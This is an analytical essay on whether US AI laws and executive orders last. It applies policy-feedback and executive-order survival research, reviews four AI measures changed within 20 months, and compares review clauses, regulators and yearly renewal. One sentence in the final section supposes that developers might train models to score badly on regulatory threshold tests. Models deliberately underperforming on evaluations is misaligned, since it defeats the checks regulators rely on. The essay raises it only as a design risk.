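Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) argues that whether a reform lasts depends on what happens after the law passes. Airline deregulation lasted because Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines then rebuilt their businesses around the new system. The 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes, but Congress soon opened new ones because few groups had a strong interest in defending a simpler tax code. Political scientists call this process policy feedback. A policy changes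 which groups have influence and what they want, and those changes then affect the policy's future.

People do not always defend a law that gives them new benefits. In 1988 President Reagan signed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which protected older people from very large medical bills. Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* describes how Congress repealed it the next year. Better-off older people had to pay a surtax for the new coverage, which they noticed before they needed the benefit. The act had passed with broad support from both parties, so such support does not guarantee that a law will last.

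Frontier AI safety laws don't easily win defenders, because nobody knows whom a law saved by preventing a disaster, while developers know what it costs them to comply. Parents may defend a chatbot law more readily because they can see whom it protects. The most likely defenders of a frontier law are probably businesses that earn money from it. For example, the bill that Illinois legislators passed in 2026 would require yearly outside audits, and auditing firms would lose that work if the state repealed the requirement.

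A credible promise that a law will last can help it survive. Maltzman and Shipan point out that people who expect a law to disappear have little reason to invest in complying with it. If AI companies wait instead of hiring compliance staff, fewer people will have a stake in the law, which makes it easier to repeal.

### How long executive orders last

Executive orders are easier to undo than laws, but presidents leave most of them in place. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) used survival analysis, which studies how long things last, on orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. She linked an order's lifespan to its own features and to later political conditions.

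In *Executive action that lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky (2024) extended Thrower's data to January 2021, for a total of nearly 6,500 orders. Presidents had never revoked 74 percent of the non-ceremonial orders. The average chance of revocation during the next presidential term was 11 percent. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the president who issued the order had governed with a friendly Congress.

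*Between Two Fires* reports that presidents altered half of the executive orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31 percent of the total, amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent, with some overlap. Presidents were less likely to alter orders when they faced a hostile Congress or high public disapproval.

Lowande and Poznansky also looked separately at orders whose effects are hard to reverse, such as those that sell land or release secret documents. Presidents revoked 21 percent of these, compared with 30 percent of the others. By this reasoning, an order to publish the results of AI safety tests would have a lasting effect even if the next president revoked it, because nobody could make the results secret again. An order telling agencies to write guidance would have a much smaller lasting effect.

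Some orders change nearly every time the presidency changes parties, which averages like these don't show. Since the 1980s, Republican presidents have barred foreign aid to organizations that provide abortions, under a rule known as the Mexico City policy. Lowande and Poznansky describe how Clinton ended it, George W. Bush restored it, Obama ended it, Trump expanded it and Biden ended it again. Trump restored it in January 2025. His order against "woke AI" could follow the same pattern if a Democrat becomes president in 2029, because it takes a side in a dispute that already divides the parties.

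### Four AI measures that governments changed

Officials changed four prominent American AI measures within 20 months of adopting them, far sooner than Ragusa's ten-year peak.

| Measure | First major change | Time until the change | Had the other party taken power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order, October 2023 | Trump revoked it, January 2025 | 15 months | Yes |
| AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | The Commerce Department renamed and redirected it, June 2025 | 19 months | Yes |
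| Colorado's AI law, May 2024 | Legislators postponed it, August 2025 | 15 months | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Legislators amended it, March 2026 | 3 months | No |

Biden's AI order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests, and told agencies to guard against discrimination by AI systems. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order and accused it of imposing "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on AI. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in a single order that rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and actions. The others covered subjects such as racial justice, LGBTQ rights and climate, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *The Public Health Impact of the 2025 Federal Executive Orders* (2026). By comparison, Trump revoked 11 Obama orders in 2017 and Bush revoked 25 Clinton orders in 2001, according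 to *Between Two Fires*.

The platform's wording suggests that the culture war contributed to the order's end. But Trump also objected to regulating AI companies, and would probably have revoked the order even if it had never mentioned discrimination. His administration kept the chief AI officer positions that the Biden administration had created at each federal agency, according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025).

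The AI Safety Institute was a Commerce Department body that tested advanced models. The Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which R Street expected to focus more on promoting innovation. CAISI kept testing models and in September 2025 published an evaluation of systems from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lewis (2018) notes that even when Congress or a president terminates an agency, another usually takes over its functions.

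Congress had not defined the institute's powers in law, so the administration could change its aims without a vote. That made it vulnerable while it was still new. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2018) predicts instead that politicians end agencies only after learning about them, so an agency's risk of being ended rises at first and falls later. The change of president explains the institute's early redirection better than its age does.

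Colorado's AI law covered systems used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They postponed it to June 30, 2026, and later revised it. Democrats controlled the state throughout, so a change of government cannot explain the delay or the revision.

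**The RAISE Act**, New York's law on frontier AI, changed for a different reason. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that legislators would amend it, as New York governors often do. The March amendments matched the terms her office had set at signing, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). They were therefore closer to the last stage of passing the law than to a reversal. The amended act was due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so its enforcement remains untested.

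In both states, legislators changed the law before it could benefit anyone. Similarly, Orrick reported in the spring of 2026 that the European Union had reached a political agreement to simplify parts of its AI Act before most of the act took effect. A broad AI law therefore seems especially vulnerable between its passage and its starting date, when companies already know what it will cost them but nobody has yet benefited from it.

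These four measures are well known partly because officials changed them, so they cannot show how many AI rules survive. States enacted nearly 100 AI laws in 2024. Congress could override state laws that the states themselves want to keep, in which case a law's support within its state would matter little.

### Broad support or stronger rules

A sponsor who wants a durable AI law could weaken it to win votes from both parties, or could pass stronger rules with one party's majority and rely on the people who benefit to defend them.

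Majority parties in Congress rarely enact their priorities over the other party's opposition. Curry and Lee's *Non-Party Government* examined votes on laws from 1973 to 2016 and found that only 32 percent of landmark laws passed the House with most of the minority party opposed, and only 19 percent passed the Senate that way. It also examined 254 majority-party priorities between 1985 and 2016. On only ten of them, or 4 percent, did the majority get most of what it wanted while most of the minority party in both chambers was opposed and none of the minority's top leaders were in support.

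Important laws have continued to pass with votes from both parties. The Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship* found that, in the decade to 2022, most of the minority party voted for 64 percent of important laws, and at least a tenth voted for 90 percent. In the Niskanen Center's *Unified or Divided Government?*, Curry and Lee write that legislation generally passes "by large, bipartisan majorities — or not at all."

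Full control of the government only modestly improves a party's chances of enacting its priorities. Curry and Lee (2022), in *One Obstacle among Many*, calculated that majority parties failed completely on 43 percent of their priorities when they controlled both chambers and the presidency, compared with 51 percent under divided government. Disagreement within the majority party caused failure more often than the filibuster did. Republicans' failure to pass an AI framework in 2026 fits this finding.

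These studies examine how laws pass, not how long they last. Some one-party laws have lasted. Curry and Lee's ten victories include the Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993, the Medicare drug benefit of 2003 and the Affordable Care Act of 2010, all still in force. Each gave millions of people a benefit they would notice losing. Ten laws are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a law can survive without the other party's votes if enough people come to depend on it.

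The choice also depends on when the sponsor expects the danger to arrive. Suppose a cross-party law and a stronger one-party law carry the two invented risks from earlier, 3 percent and 8 percent a year respectively. The last column shows what share of the stronger law's protection the cross-party law must provide to be equally valuable.

| When the danger arrives | Chance the cross-party law is in force | Chance the one-party law is in force | Protection the cross-party law must provide |
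|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 94% | 85% | 90% |
| Year 10 | 74% | 43% | 59% |
| Year 20 | 54% | 19% | 35% |

Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within two years should give up very little to win the other party's votes, because a law passed with or without those votes would probably still be in force by then. Someone worried about a danger 20 years away could accept a law only about a third as strong. The example assumes that both bills would pass and that cross-party laws are more likely to last. Maltzman and Shipan's findings cast some doubt on the second assumption.

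It also leaves out the effect on other AI bills. Voters learn from a party-line vote which side their party is on, and if Carmines and Stimson are right about how issues become partisan, they may adopt their party's position. The sponsor might win one strong law but make every later AI bill harder to pass with bipartisan support.

Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so a Democratic Congress will need Republican support for almost any AI law. Passing a law without the other party is a more realistic choice in states where one party controls the legislature and the governor's office. In New York, Democrats are unlikely to lose power soon, so a one-party law there may be safer than the table suggests. But the party that passed a law can also change its mind, as happened in Colorado.

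### Whether AI rules should last

A durable law can still be a bad one, especially when the technology changes quickly. Biden's order applied its reporting rule to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If the computing needed to build an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take one twenty-seventh as many, about 3.7 × 10²⁴. A law that kept the original threshold would then not cover some models as capable as the ones it was written for.

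R Street argues that lawmakers should not try to anticipate every problem with AI and that policy should develop in small steps. This is a good reason to avoid fixing technical details permanently in law, but a weaker argument against lasting duties, such as testing a model before releasing it, because those can remain useful as models change.

Lawmakers have several ways to keep a rule current:

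| Design | What happens if legislators do nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review clause | The law continues after the review | Legislators can ignore the review |
| Standing regulator | The regulator keeps updating the details | A new government can change its leaders, budget or aims |
| Yearly renewal | The rule expires | Opponents get a new chance to end it every year |

A review clause is easy to add and keeps the law in force, but it may not lead to any change. The bans on AI personhood do not even have an expiry date. A review is more likely to matter if the law names who must carry it out and requires legislators to vote on the recommendations.

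A standing regulator can respond faster, as Britain's embryo regulator has by ruling on individual research projects. The AI Safety Institute shows why it helps to write a regulator's duties into law. A president could still appoint leaders who enforced those duties weakly, but could not abolish the duties without Congress.

Yearly renewal is usually the riskiest design. A rule with a 90 percent chance of renewal each year has about a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years. The Dickey-Wicker rider has survived yearly renewal because it is part of a must-pass spending bill, but renewal has not kept its wording up to date.

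Lawmakers could also make a threshold adjust automatically, as Social Security payments rise with prices. An AI law could apply to any model whose scores on specified tests came close to those of the best models. Developers might then train their models to score badly on those tests, so a regulator would need the power to replace the tests. For a frontier safety law, the best combination is probably a permanent duty to test models, a regulator that can update the tests and thresholds, and a review every two or three years. That would let the technical rules change without giving opponents a chance every year to end the duty.
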